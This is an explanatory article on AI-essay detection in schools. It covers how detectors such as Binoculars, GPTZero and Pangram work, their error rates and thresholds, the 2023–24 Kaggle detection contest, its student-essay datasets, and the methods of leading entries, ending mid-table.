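# Detecting AI-generated student essays: the Kaggle competition, the essay datasets and the limits of detectors in schools

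## How can software tell a machine-written essay from a student's?

AI essay detection is the attempt to tell from an essay's wording whether it was written by a person or by a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, any student with a browser could get a passable essay on almost any school topic in under a minute, and teachers, testing companies and software firms began looking for ways to recognise such essays. In the winter of 2023–24, thousands of teams worked on the problem, using essays from US schools, in a contest on Kaggle, a website where programmers compete to build predictive models. Schools and universities meanwhile bought commercial detectors such as Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram.

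A detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. If the score passes a set threshold, the detector flags the text as AI-written.

The plagiarism checkers schools already had are of little use for detecting AI-written essays. They look for strings of words that a submission shares with web pages, journal articles and earlier student papers, but an AI essay usually has no source to match. Hao (2026), who works at the American testing company ETS, writes in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that such essays are often original compositions that don't closely resemble anything in any database. Turnitin, which made its name in plagiarism checking, therefore reports an AI percentage that is "different from and independent of the similarity score", according to its *AI writing detection in the new enhanced Similarity Report view*.

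Matching works when an exam board reuses a small set of essay prompts. The board can have a language model answer each prompt a couple of hundred times, then compare every candidate's essay with those answers. Hao and a colleague built a tool for this, GPTCollider, which can find long passages that a candidate's essay shares with a machine's answer to the same question. Hao considers it impractical where prompts are numerous or keep changing, as they do in most schoolwork. Unless the school has a record of the student's keystrokes, or the AI company has put a hidden watermark in its model's output, a detector can use only the style and statistics of the finished text.

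Those statistics come from how the text was made. A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, given the words so far. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the essay is finished.

### Learning from labelled essays

The most common kind of detector is a trained classifier. Its builders collect a large set of essays, label each one "human" or "AI", and train a program on them. The program adjusts its internal weights until it gives AI essays high scores and human essays low ones, so the builders don't have to specify what machine prose looks like.

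The older way of doing this begins by turning each essay into a list of counts. TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", counts how often each word or short sequence of letters occurs in the essay and gives more weight to the rarer ones. In its simplest version the weight of a word is

count in this essay × log(number of essays ÷ number of essays containing the word).

Suppose the collection holds 1,000 essays, and each use of a word counts for the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the number of essays containing it. "The" occurs in all of them, so each use counts for log(1), which is 0. "Testament" occurs in only ten, so each use counts for log(100), or about 4.6. A simple classifier such as logistic regression then learns a positive or negative weight for each of these thousands of numbers, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1.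 If AI essays in the training data use "testament" more often than student essays do, the word raises the score.

Builders can also measure sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical errors. *Assessing Classical Machine Learning and Transformer-based Approaches for Detecting AI-Generated Research Text* (2025) summarises an experiment in which ETS researchers gave one classifier nearly 200 measurements from the company's automatic essay-scoring software.

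The newer method replaces counting with a ready-made language model, typically RoBERTa (from Facebook) or DeBERTa (from Microsoft). These mid-sized models are designed to analyse text rather than chat, and have already learned a good deal about English from a huge body of writing. The builders add a small output layer that gives a score, then fine-tune the model, which means showing it labelled essays and adjusting all its weights slightly after each batch to reduce its mistakes. The model learns which patterns matter, and these may involve word order and context that no table of counts would capture.

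According to Hao, fine-tuned models tend to be slightly more accurate than detectors built on counted features when the essays resemble their training data. But it is hard to see how fine-tuned models reach their decisions, and their accuracy can fall sharply on essays that answer new prompts or come from new language models. Detectors built on counted features are easier to inspect, and Hao finds that they tend to hold up better on such essays.

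Either way, a classifier will seize on whatever separates the two piles, including things that have nothing to do with authorship. If all the AI essays in the training set have curly quotation marks and all the human ones straight, the program can get a perfect training score by checking the quotation marks. If the AI essays are about climate change and the human essays about school uniforms, it can learn the topic. Much of the craft lies in closing off these shortcuts. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company went about it:

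1. They gathered about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier, so that almost no AI text could slip in under the wrong label.
2. For a human document they had a language model produce a "mirror", a matching AI text. The model might first write a title for a student's essay, then write a new essay under that title. Topic then gives nothing away, since both versions share it.
3. They trained a first classifier on a portion of these pairs and ran it over the rest of the human documents.
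4. Wherever it wrongly flagged a human text, they added that text and a fresh mirror to the training set, and trained again.

Step 4 matters most for students because it focuses training on the human writing that looks most like a machine's. Emi and Spero say it cut false flags by orders of magnitude on some kinds of text. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, though the method seems reasonable.

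According to Langara College in Vancouver, the commercial detector Turnitin cuts a paper into segments of a few hundred words, scores each sentence from 0 to 1, and uses these scores to estimate how much of the paper is AI-written. The percentage a teacher sees is therefore a share of the text, but it is easy to misread as the probability that the student cheated. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on that company's detector, describes the same confusion. A result of "50% AI" could mean that the program is certain that half of the essay is AI-written, or that it is 50% sure that all of it is. To address this, the company trained its classifier on three categories, human, AI and mixed, with a separate score for each sentence.

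### Measuring predictability

A statistical detector needs few or no labelled essays. It uses an existing language model to measure how predictable the essay is. Since language models tend to produce likely words, a text full of likely words looks machine-made.

The usual measure is perplexity. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, part of a widely used software manual, defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood. For an essay of N words:

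perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(word i | earlier words))

To calculate perplexity, the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then takes the logarithm of the probability it gave each token, averages the logarithms, flips the sign and undoes the logarithm. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A four-word phrase with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 has a perplexity of about 2.8. Replacing the last word with one that has a probability of 0.001 raises the perplexity to about 11. One unlikely word can change the perplexity of a short text much more than that of a long one.

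When GPTZero launched in January 2023, it measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. In *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, its founder, Tian, gives the example that after "Hi there, I am an AI", the word "assistant" has low perplexity and "potato" has high perplexity. Tian's rule of thumb was that a text with a perplexity above 85 was more likely than not written by a person. The early GPTZero also measured "burstiness", or how much perplexity varies within a document. It tends to vary more in human writing, where a strange sentence often follows a plain one. By autumn 2023 the company had replaced both measures with a trained classifier, although popular explanations of how detectors work still mention them.

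Perplexity on its own has two serious faults. Famous texts look machine-made because they appear so often in training data that language models can predict their wording. Perplexity is also calculated without the prompt the writer was given. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this "the capybara problem". They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt, "capybara" next to "astrophysicist" is very improbable, so the passage has high perplexity and is mistaken for human writing. A student's own work can also be mistaken for a machine's, because a conventional answer to a conventional question will be predictable.

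Their remedy, Binoculars, compares two closely related language models. One model measures the perplexity of the text as usual. The program then has the other model predict the next word at every point in the text, and works out how improbable those predictions are, on average, to the first model. This second quantity, the cross-perplexity, estimates how surprising a machine's choices would have been in the same places. The score is the ratio of the two (both as logarithms):

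Binoculars score = log perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

A strange topic raises both numbers, so its effect on the score largely cancels out. The score then reflects how odd the writer's choices were compared with those a machine would have made, and a low score points to a machine. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well under the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-written. Binoculars still misclassified some famous texts. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried were classified as machine-written.

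On news, creative writing and student essays, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts without being trained on any ChatGPT examples, and wrongly flagged about one human text in 10,000. Later tests were harder. In 2025, the organisers of PAN, a yearly series of text forensics contests, gave entrants a mixture of fiction, news and essays in which they had disguised some AI texts to look more human. *LOG-AID* (Titze and Halvani, 2025) reproduces the results. Binoculars, which runs two large neural networks, misclassified about 20% of the human texts and 20% of the AI texts. The organisers' baseline, a TF-IDF classifier based on word counts, misclassified roughly 13 to 15% of each. TF-IDF had some advantage because it could learn from the contest's own training texts, which Binoculars could not.

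Many detectors combine the two approaches. Titze and Halvani's entry computed several measures of predictability and passed them to a logistic regression, which learned from labelled texts how much weight to give each. It finished between Binoculars and TF-IDF.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Whatever its method, a detector gives each essay a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an essay is flagged as AI-written. The threshold determines the false positive rate, which is the share of human essays wrongly flagged, and the false negative rate, which is the share of AI essays missed. Raising it wrongly flags fewer human essays but misses more AI essays.

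Researchers often prefer a single figure. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen AI essay gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human essay. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. No threshold enters into it. The F1 score does depend on a threshold, and combines the share of AI essays caught (recall) with the share of flags that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

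An example with six essays shows how these figures can mislead. Suppose a detector gives three AI essays the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three human essays 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair an AI essay with a human one. The AI essay scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Despite this high AUC, a detector with its threshold at the midpoint, 0.5, wrongly flags one of the three human essays, the one that scored 0.6, and misses one of the three AI essays, the one that scored 0.4.

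Moving the threshold changes the errors while the AUC stays at 0.89:

| Threshold | Students wrongly flagged | AI essays missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.65 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.80 |

A threshold of 0.35 gives the best F1 score but leads to one false accusation. A threshold of 0.65 gives the second-best score with no false accusations. A school would much rather miss a cheat than punish an honest student, but F1 doesn't take that preference into account.

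Hans and colleagues consider AUC and F1 inadequate on their own because false positives do the most harm. They found that AUC is often unrelated to how many AI texts a detector catches when its false positive rate must stay below 1%. They instead fix a tolerable false positive rate, 0.01% in their case, and then measure how many AI texts the detector catches. Otherwise, a detector can look better at catching AI text simply by flagging more texts of every kind. Emi and Spero use a 1% false positive rate to compare detectors, as do Adam and colleagues for open-source ones.

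Users can undo a detector's careful setting without noticing if they count its less certain verdicts as AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT's release, so practically every flag was a mistake. Both detectors made very few mistakes when only firm "AI" verdicts counted. With GPTZero, accepting less confident verdicts raised the false positive rate slightly, and counting "mixed" verdicts as AI use raised it somewhat more. Doing both raised it about tenfold. Turnitin guards against one version of this problem by showing teachers an asterisk instead of a score when the result is below 20%, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide.

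### Why not just ask ChatGPT?

Asking a chatbot whether it wrote an essay is unreliable, though many teachers have tried it. A chatbot normally has no record of what it has written for other people, so it cannot look the essay up. It generates a plausible reply instead, and "Yes, I wrote that" is as plausible as "No". OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* tells teachers that such replies "are random and have no basis in fact".

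A chatbot might still judge an essay by its style, even with no memory of writing it, but models of the ChatGPT era did this poorly. *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (Leinonen and Denny, 2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on real answers from a first-year programming course at the University of Auckland, mixed with answers GPT-4o had written itself. On one-sentence answers, it labelled 67% of the students' answers and 30% of its own as AI-written. When GPT-4o had been told to write like a student, it identified 3% of its own answers. It did better on longer reflective pieces, identifying 64% of those it had written without that instruction, but it still labelled 17% of the students' pieces as AI-written. Asking a chatbot how sure it is doesn't help either. *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* (2025) found that the confidence figures from GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4 and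 Gemini 2.5 Pro had no meaningful connection with accuracy.

The newest language models detect AI-written text much better than earlier ones. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had fifteen language models judge 1,000 human texts and 15,000 AI texts. Models from 2023 and early 2024 labelled nearly everything human and averaged an F1 score of 0.23. Several from the next generation flagged too many human texts as AI. The 2026 models averaged 0.93. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used about 36,000 documents, including student essays. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, matching Pangram, and flagged one of 9,687 human texts, while Pangram flagged none. GPT-4o had reached 55% accuracy on a smaller sample of the same material.

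The best chatbots can detect AI writing, at least under the conditions of that test, so the blanket warning that chatbots cannot do this is out of date for them. Desai and colleagues used a long, fixed instruction that made the model list its evidence, with quotations, before giving a verdict. A teacher who asks a free chatbot "did you write this?" is using a much cruder method, often with a weaker model.

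Asking a language model whether it wrote an essay is also still unreliable. Yuan and colleagues found that language models were not consistently better at spotting their own writing than anyone else's. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in their study, to name the exact model behind texts from models released in 2026, and it was right once in 1,792 attempts.

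## What did the Kaggle competition ask, and what essays did it use?

The Kaggle competition, "LLM - Detect AI Generated Text", opened on 31 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, and closed on 22 January 2024. Contestants had to build a detector that could tell essays written by a large language model (LLM) from those written by students in American middle and high schools.

The Learning Agency Lab, an education organisation that had already run Kaggle contests on student writing, organised the competition with Scott Crossley, a linguist at Vanderbilt University, and his graduate student Yu Tian, who is not the Tian behind GPTZero. According to The Learning Agency's *How Keystrokes Could Curb ChatGPT Plagiarism*, the competition offered $110,000 in prizes and attracted more than 5,000 competitors, the eleventh-highest turnout of any Kaggle contest. Chamezopoulos, Herrmannova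 and colleagues (2024), who ran a similar contest for scientific papers, report in *Overview of the DagPap24 Shared Task on Detecting Automatically Generated Scientific Papers* that 4,300 teams made over 110,000 submissions, or about 26 per team.

The competition gave one set of prizes to the programs with the best scores, whatever hardware they needed. A second set went to programs that scored well and ran fast on an ordinary processor (a CPU), without the graphics chips that large neural networks usually depend on. A school district could afford to run a program of the second kind on every essay its students hand in.

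### Three AI essays to learn from

Kaggle gave contestants a training file of 1,378 essays. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), which later used the file, reports that students wrote 1,375 of them and AI wrote three. Three AI essays are too few to train a classifier, so contestants had to find or generate more themselves.

The file covered only two essay prompts. "Car-free cities" required an explanatory essay on the advantages of limiting car use, and "Does the electoral college work?" required an argument about how Americans elect their president. Students had articles to read before they wrote. The file contained 707 student essays on the first prompt and 668 on the second, and they read like ordinary schoolwork. One student praises life without cars, then raises an objection: "suppose it rains one day, how do you get to work?"

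The essays that decided the contest were in a second set of about 9,000, which contestants never saw. This set covered more prompts, and its AI essays came from a mixture of language models that the hosts did not disclose. Each team uploaded its program, and Kaggle ran it on the hidden essays without internet access, so the program could not send them to ChatGPT or a commercial detector and copy the answer.

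Kaggle scored each program by its AUC, which is more informative than accuracy when one kind of essay is rare. On the training file, a program that calls every essay human is right 99.8% of the time but has an AUC of only 0.5. However, a team could win without anyone checking how many students its program would wrongly flag at the threshold a school might use.

### The two leaderboards

Kaggle divided the hidden essays into two parts. During the contest, a public leaderboard ranked teams by their AUC on one part. Scores on the other part stayed secret until the deadline and determined the private leaderboard, which decided the prizes.

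Kaggle does this because a public score gives teams information about the essays used to calculate it. Suppose a team uploads 26 versions of its program and keeps the one with the best public score. Some of that version's lead will be real, and some will be luck with those particular essays, which won't carry over to essays that played no part in the choice. The more versions a team tries, the more luck can add to its best score.

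The final ranking was very different from the public one. The entrant in eighth place had climbed 1,023 places, according to clist.by (2024), a site that tracks programming contests.

Chamezopoulos and colleagues complain that many competitors focused on guessing the instructions the hosts had given their language models. A team that guessed correctly could raise its score by training on generated essays much like the hidden test essays. The researchers warn that the contest's findings may not carry over to real use, because each student who uses a chatbot words the request differently and a teacher has no single set of instructions to guess.

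### How the hosts made the AI essays

After the contest, the hosts released its data as AIDE ("AI Detection for Essays"). The Learning Agency's *Datasets* describes it as 10,000 essays on seven prompts, written by students and various language models. Anyone may reuse the essays with attribution.

In a second paper, *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026), Inoshita, Omura and colleagues set out how AIDE's makers produced the AI essays:

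1. They used several models, among them Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.
2. With each request they showed the model three student essays, picked at random, as examples of what to write.
3. They set the "temperature", which controls how often a model picks an unlikely word, between 1.0 and 1.6.
4. They threw out near-duplicates and implausible essays, made the formatting uniform, and matched the statistics of the remaining texts to those of the student essays. About one essay in ten survived.

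Temperature affects how easily a generated essay can be detected. At a temperature of T, the program raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose only two words are possible at some point in an essay, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A temperature of 1 leaves these values unchanged, but a temperature of 1.6 changes them to about 0.70 and 0.30, so the less likely word appears about 50% more often. Over a whole essay this raises the perplexity, which makes the essay harder to identify for a detector that looks for predictable text.

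The last step closed some of the shortcuts, such as differences in formatting, that a trained classifier would otherwise take.

A student who pastes the question into ChatGPT and hands in the reply does none of this, so the contest's AI essays were probably harder to recognise by style than much of the AI writing teachers receive. The task was easier than a teacher's in other respects. The essays answered only seven prompts, and each was labelled as either a student's or a machine's, with no category for a student's draft that a chatbot had polished.

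If the list of models applies to the hidden essays, contestants could not have generated training data from all of those models, even if they had known which ones were used. The list includes Gemini Ultra, which Google released to the public only in February 2024, after the contest had ended.

### PERSUADE, the main source of student essays

Student essays were much easier to come by than AI ones, because the hosts had published a large collection before the contest. Its name is PERSUADE, for "Persuasive Essays for Rating, Selecting, and Understanding Argumentative and Discourse Elements". According to *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation*, which introduces its second edition, it holds over 25,000 argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 12, roughly ages 11 to 18. (The Learning Agency's catalogue of datasets says over 14,000, but its other pages agree with the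 higher figure.)

The project aimed to build programs that could give students feedback on their arguments, and had nothing to do with cheating. In *Improving Student Writing Through AI*, Smith (2025) of The Learning Agency traces it to a 2019 conversation about how little school writing was available for training software. Eight organisations and states supplied about 600,000 essays, from which the project's staff selected the final 25,000. Twenty-four experienced writing teachers then marked up the parts of each argument, such as claims, evidence, counterclaims and rebuttals. Each essay also has a score for overall quality.

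The PERSUADE project began long before ChatGPT, so researchers can be fairly sure that students wrote the essays themselves. The dataset also records each writer's grade, gender and race or ethnicity, and for some writers whether they were still learning English, had a disability or came from a poor household. Researchers can use this information to check whether a detector wrongly flags one group of students more often than another.

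PERSUADE's weakness is that its essays answer only 15 prompts, an average of about 1,700 essays each. Students read source texts before answering some prompts and wrote from their own knowledge and opinions for others. The titles include "Exploring Venus", "The Face on Mars", "Driverless cars", "Phones and driving" and "Seeking multiple opinions", as well as the two in the contest's training file. A detector trained on PERSUADE is therefore trained on work by many students that covers very few subjects and only one kind of school writing, with no lab reports, book reviews or personal statements.

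### How contestants filled the gap

Within days of the opening, contestants were generating AI essays and sharing them on Kaggle. These collections became known as the DAIGT datasets, from the contest's title. The Kaggle user thedrcat, whose real name is Darek Kłeczek, pulled several of them together in *daigt proper train dataset* (2023), explaining that the contest had no proper training data and that it therefore seemed worth making some. The set grew quickly:

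| Version | Date | What went in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 November 2023 | PERSUADE; the official training essays; ChatGPT texts from two other contestants; texts by the open models Llama 70B and Falcon 180B; Kłeczek's own essays from various models |
| 3 | 3 November 2023 | Over 2,400 more texts, by Mistral 7B, a small open model |
| 4 | 5 November 2023 | 2,000 more essays, by Anthropic's Claude |

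Kłeczek recorded the instruction used to generate each AI essay, where known, and divided the essays into ten parts with the same mix of sources, so that contestants could train on nine and test on the tenth. This split makes the test easy because essays from every source appear in both the training and test data.

Working quickly made errors more likely. One source was a collection by the user MOTH, posted as alejopaullier's *DAIGT External Dataset*, with 2,421 student texts and 2,421 by ChatGPT. MOTH had made the ChatGPT texts for an earlier contest and shared them after finding them surprisingly similar to what this one needed. According to a correction now at the top of the page, the "text" column, which a user might take for the AI writing, holds the student texts, and the ChatGPT texts are in another column. Anyone who mixed up the two would have trained a detector to label 2,421 pieces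 of student writing as machine-written. The student texts came from a contest on essays by English learners, a group that schools have particular reason not to accuse wrongly.

Other contestants tried to match the hidden essay prompts, though they had to guess all but the two that the hosts had revealed. The user carlmcbrideellis, in *LLM: 7 Prompt Training Dataset*, combined student essays on seven PERSUADE prompts with available AI essays. The second version had 13,712 human texts and 1,638 AI texts. The third replaced "Seeking multiple opinions" and "Phones and driving" with "Driverless cars" and "A Cowboy Who Rode the Waves". The fourth added essays by Google's PaLM, which brought the totals to 14,247 human texts and 3,004 AI texts.

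Even then, students had written more than four-fifths of the essays. In the second version the share was 89%, so a program that never flags anything would be 89% accurate. An accuracy of 90% on this set would therefore be little evidence that a detector can recognize AI-generated essays.

### The datasets that outlived the contest

Researchers still train and test detectors on these collections, often without saying exactly which one they used. The names are easy to confuse. The "DAIGT v2" in later papers appears to be a separate, larger release, not the second version of Kłeczek's first set. Amangeldi, Alikhanov and colleagues (2026) use DAIGT v2 in *AI Generated Text Detection* and give its size as about 44,800 texts, 61% of them human-written. Lai, Zhang and Chen (2024) refer only to "the DAIGT dataset" in *Adaptive Ensembles of Fine-Tuned Transformers for LLM-Generated Text Detection*.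 The set they used was almost the same size, but 67% human-written.

The name "AIDE" is also ambiguous. The Learning Agency describes 10,000 essays on seven prompts, but both papers by Inoshita and colleagues use the name for a set whose student essays are the 1,375 in the official training file, which cover only two prompts. They had almost no AI essays to go with these, so for their study of originality they generated more with GPT-4.1-mini, a later OpenAI model, to reach 1,000. A result "on AIDE" can therefore depend largely on AI essays that were never part of the contest.

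Another dataset, sunilthite's *LLM - Detect AI Generated Text Dataset*, has 29,145 essays, listed in its description as "more than 28,000". It has one column for the text and one for the label.

| Dataset | Human texts | AI texts | Essay prompts | Models behind the AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official training file | 1,375 | 3 | 2 | Not disclosed |
| AIDE, full release | 10,000 in total | (included in total) | 7 | PaLM 2, Gemini 1.0, GPT-4 |
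| 7 Prompt Training Dataset, version 4 | 14,247 | 3,004 | 7 | PaLM and others |
| DAIGT v2, as Amangeldi and colleagues describe it | about 27,300 | about 17,500 | PERSUADE's 15 | GPT models, open models and others |
| DAIGT, as Lai and colleagues describe it | 29,792 | 14,414 | Not stated | ChatGPT, Llama 70B and others |
| sunilthite's set | 29,145 in total | (included in total) | Not stated | Not stated |

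Kaggle also hosts a far larger collection, *AI Vs Human Text*, with nearly half a million texts. Its size doesn't necessarily make it better, since a detector learns little from more essays on a topic it has already seen thousands of times, such as car-free cities.

These sets have few essay prompts, so dividing one at random puts essays on the same topics in both the training and test sets. Amangeldi and colleagues first divided DAIGT v2 and a collection of questions and answers this way, and even a simple word-counting classifier got suspiciously good results. They concluded that it was learning the vocabulary of each topic, so they started again and kept all the essays on a topic together in either the training or the test set. This is difficult with sunilthite's set because the file doesn't record which question an essay answers or which model wrote it. A user would have to work out the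 topics from the essays.

Length also helps distinguish AI texts from human ones. In the set that Lai and colleagues used, the human texts averaged 467 words and the AI texts 369. A program could do better than chance by counting words, but that method would not catch a student who asked the chatbot for 500. Lai and colleagues happened to reduce this problem by giving their detectors at most the first 256 tokens of each text, about 200 words.

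The collections also overlap. Kłeczek's set and the seven-prompt set both contain student essays from PERSUADE, and both include the official training file. A researcher who trains a detector on one set and tests it on the other may think the test essays are new, when many of the student essays were also in the training data with the correct labels. To avoid this, the researcher has to compare the texts themselves and remove duplicates before training.

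## How did the best Kaggle entries work, and why did scores fall on the hidden essays?

Contestants trained their detectors on different kinds of data. The winning team trained language models to write like school students and used the output as training data. The sixth-place entrant trained a detector on student essays alone. Many others started from a publicly shared method that trained detectors on the hidden test essays themselves. Entries built on that method did well on the public leaderboard, but a typical one scored about 0.06 AUC lower on the private leaderboard, which decided the prizes.

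### First place: essays by imitation students

The winning team, who published their code as *llm-detect-ai*, first dealt with the shortage of AI essays. They fine-tuned open language models from many families, including GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia, Falcon, MPT, Llama and Mistral, on PERSUADE, the hosts' large collection of student essays. By learning to predict the next word in these essays, the models picked up the habits of teenage writers and could then generate any number of student-like essays. A detector trained on such essays can't rely on the polish that distinguishes ordinary chatbot writing.

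The team trained three kinds of model to use in detection:

1. **Large language models turned into classifiers.** Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of computer memory, so the team used a shortcut called LoRA. It leaves each big table of weights, W, as it is and learns a correction made from two thin tables, so that W becomes W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. A correction built from tables 16 columns wide and 16 rows high needs only about 131,000. The two training runs took about three and four hours on four high-end graphics chips.
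2. **A DeBERTa model trained to rank.** An ordinary classifier learns to give each essay the right label. A ranking model learns from comparisons, and its training penalises it when a human essay scores close to or above an AI essay. A common penalty is log(1 + exp(human score − AI score)). If the AI essay scores 2 and the human essay 0, the penalty is about 0.13. If the scores are the other way round, it is about 2.13. This suits a contest judged by AUC, which depends only on how often AI essays outscore human ones.
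3. **An embedding model.** This turns each essay into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. Training pulls essays with the same label together and pushes essays with different labels apart. The team used the map to find the nearest neighbours of each test essay. If most of an essay's neighbours are machine-written, it probably is too.

The fifth-place team reported that a private score of 0.977 would have placed them third, so the top two entries must have scored at least about 0.977.

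### Fifth place: a million texts that were not school essays

The fifth-place team also tried to imitate student writing by fine-tuning Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B on PERSUADE. They generated about 237,000 essays this way but found them of little use, because their detectors quickly learned the peculiarities of those essays and did poorly on anything else. Everything related to PERSUADE made up only 1% of the final training data.

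Most of the rest came from the Pile, a huge public collection of varied English text. The team cut documents short and had one of 14 language models continue each one, then added the real ending to the training set as human writing and the generated ending as AI writing. They made about 512,000 pairs this way and another 233,000 from a second collection. They also ran earlier detectors over 1.5 million human web texts and kept the roughly 125,000 that the detectors misjudged most, much as Pangram does with human texts it wrongly flags as AI.

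While generating this material, the team noticed that their detectors were worst at recognising text made at a temperature close to 1. At a temperature of 1, a model samples words using the probabilities it learned from human writing, without adjusting them. Some of the hosts' AI essays, made at temperatures of 1.0 and above, fell in this range.

One DeBERTa model trained on this mixture scored 0.970 on the private leaderboard by itself. The team then used its full-length detectors to score all the hidden test essays, and trained two "student" models to reproduce those scores from random snippets of 128 or 256 characters. The team theorized that the students would pick up quirks of wording in the test set. This raised the score to 0.977, but the version the team entered also included a hastily trained model of another type, Mamba, and scored 0.972.

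The extra step may not have been worth much. Another of the team's DeBERTa models reached 0.976 without it.

### Sixth place: a detector trained only on students

davin11's *entropy-based-text-detector*, the program that finished sixth, is much simpler. It uses phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, to calculate a handful of measurements for each essay, all based on entropy.

Entropy measures how spread out a language model's predictions for the next word are. If the possible next words have probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p log p. It is about 1.39 when four words are equally likely, and about 0.17 when one word has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each. Entropy depends on the probabilities of all the possible next words, while perplexity depends only on those of the words the writer used. Binoculars uses a similar idea.

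These measurements go into a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around a single group rather than between two. Here the group was the 1,375 student essays in the official training file. The farther an essay falls outside the boundary, the less it resembles student work. The entrant trained the detector without any AI essays, but used some from one of the DAIGT datasets to choose the most useful measurements.

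The program ran on a single graphics chip of a type released in 2016. Its score must have been between 0.96 (eighth place) and 0.972 (fifth place). The training essays answered only two questions, so most of the test essays were on subjects the detector had not been trained on.

A one-class detector flags writing that is unlike the student essays it was trained on, whether or not AI wrote it. It might therefore flag an essay by an adult or a very unusual student.

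### The recipe that everyone could copy

Kaggle contestants often publish working programs, called notebooks, while a contest is still running. A user called datafan07 shared an approach that others improved and passed around until a notebook scoring 0.960 on the public leaderboard was, in one prizewinner's words, "well-known". It has four steps:

1. Build a new vocabulary from the test essays.
2. List every run of three to five vocabulary items that occurs in the test essays.
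3. Calculate the TF-IDF weight of each of these runs in the training essays, usually the DAIGT v2 set.
4. Train several simple classifiers on the weights and average their scores.

The first step uses byte-pair encoding, which *Enhancing Text Authenticity* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. The program starts with single characters, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side, and merges it into a new item. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. In "the then them", the letters "t" and "h" occur together three times, so the program can merge them into "th", and then merge "th" with "e" to make "the". Frequent words end up as single items, while rare words stay split into several.

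Building the vocabulary from the test essays tailors it to them. If "becuase" is a common misspelling there, it gets its own entry, and "becuase it is" becomes a phrase the classifier can count. A vocabulary built from edited prose would break the misspelling into fragments. The second step fits the program more closely to the test essays by ignoring any phrase in the training essays that never occurs in them.

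The 12th-place entrant, who gave this method 85% of the weight in the final score and DeBERTa 15%, acknowledged that taking the phrases from the test set was "tantamount to leaking data (features) from the test set", but saw no reason not to do it, since leaks are useful on Kaggle. Leakage means that information from a test gets into a program's preparation. The contest's format allowed this, and the program never had the correct answers, but its preparation did use text from the essays it would have to classify.

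The method also needed little computing power, which attracted contestants aiming for the efficiency prizes. The third-placed team for efficiency started with the 0.960 notebook, which took over two hours to run. They dropped two of its classifiers, trained another for fewer rounds and stopped counting runs of five, which halved the number of features from about four million. The program then finished in eight minutes with a public score above 0.956.

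Zhang and colleagues combined the same methods with 12 DeBERTa models and reported an AUC of 0.975. Their ensemble of simple classifiers without DeBERTa scored 0.917. The two versions used slightly different simple classifiers, so DeBERTa may not account for the whole difference. The paper describes its test data only as "comprehensive", but a reference to "public scores" suggests the figures come from the Kaggle contest.

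### Twenty-first place: guessing the answers and learning from the guesses

The entrant who finished 21st went furthest in learning from the test essays. The program first used a simple classifier, trained on PERSUADE's 15 essay prompts, to assign each test essay to a prompt. The entrant knew that the hidden essays covered five prompts, so the program kept the five assigned most often and discarded the DAIGT essays on the other ten. It then corrected spelling in the training and test essays, applied the public recipe, and combined the resulting scores with those of DistilRoBERTa, a small neural network.

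The entrant called the next step the "secret sauce". The program ranked all the test essays by score, labelled the top 1,000 "AI" and the bottom 1,000 "human", and added them to the training set as if these provisional labels, known as pseudo-labels, were correct. It then retrained and rescored every test essay. It repeated this four or five times, labelling 200 to 250 more essays at each end every time.

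This can work because a detector's most extreme scores are usually its most reliable ones. The 2,000 essays with those scores contain the phrases, spelling and formatting of the test set, which the borrowed training essays lack. Retraining on them lets the detector use those clues to classify essays with less extreme scores. But any wrong labels also become training data, so retraining can reinforce the detector's mistakes.

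The program then took the 50 essays nearest the middle of the ranking, found the ten training essays most similar to them, retrained, and replaced the 50 scores.

| Version of the 21st-place program | Public AUC | Private AUC |
|---|---|---|
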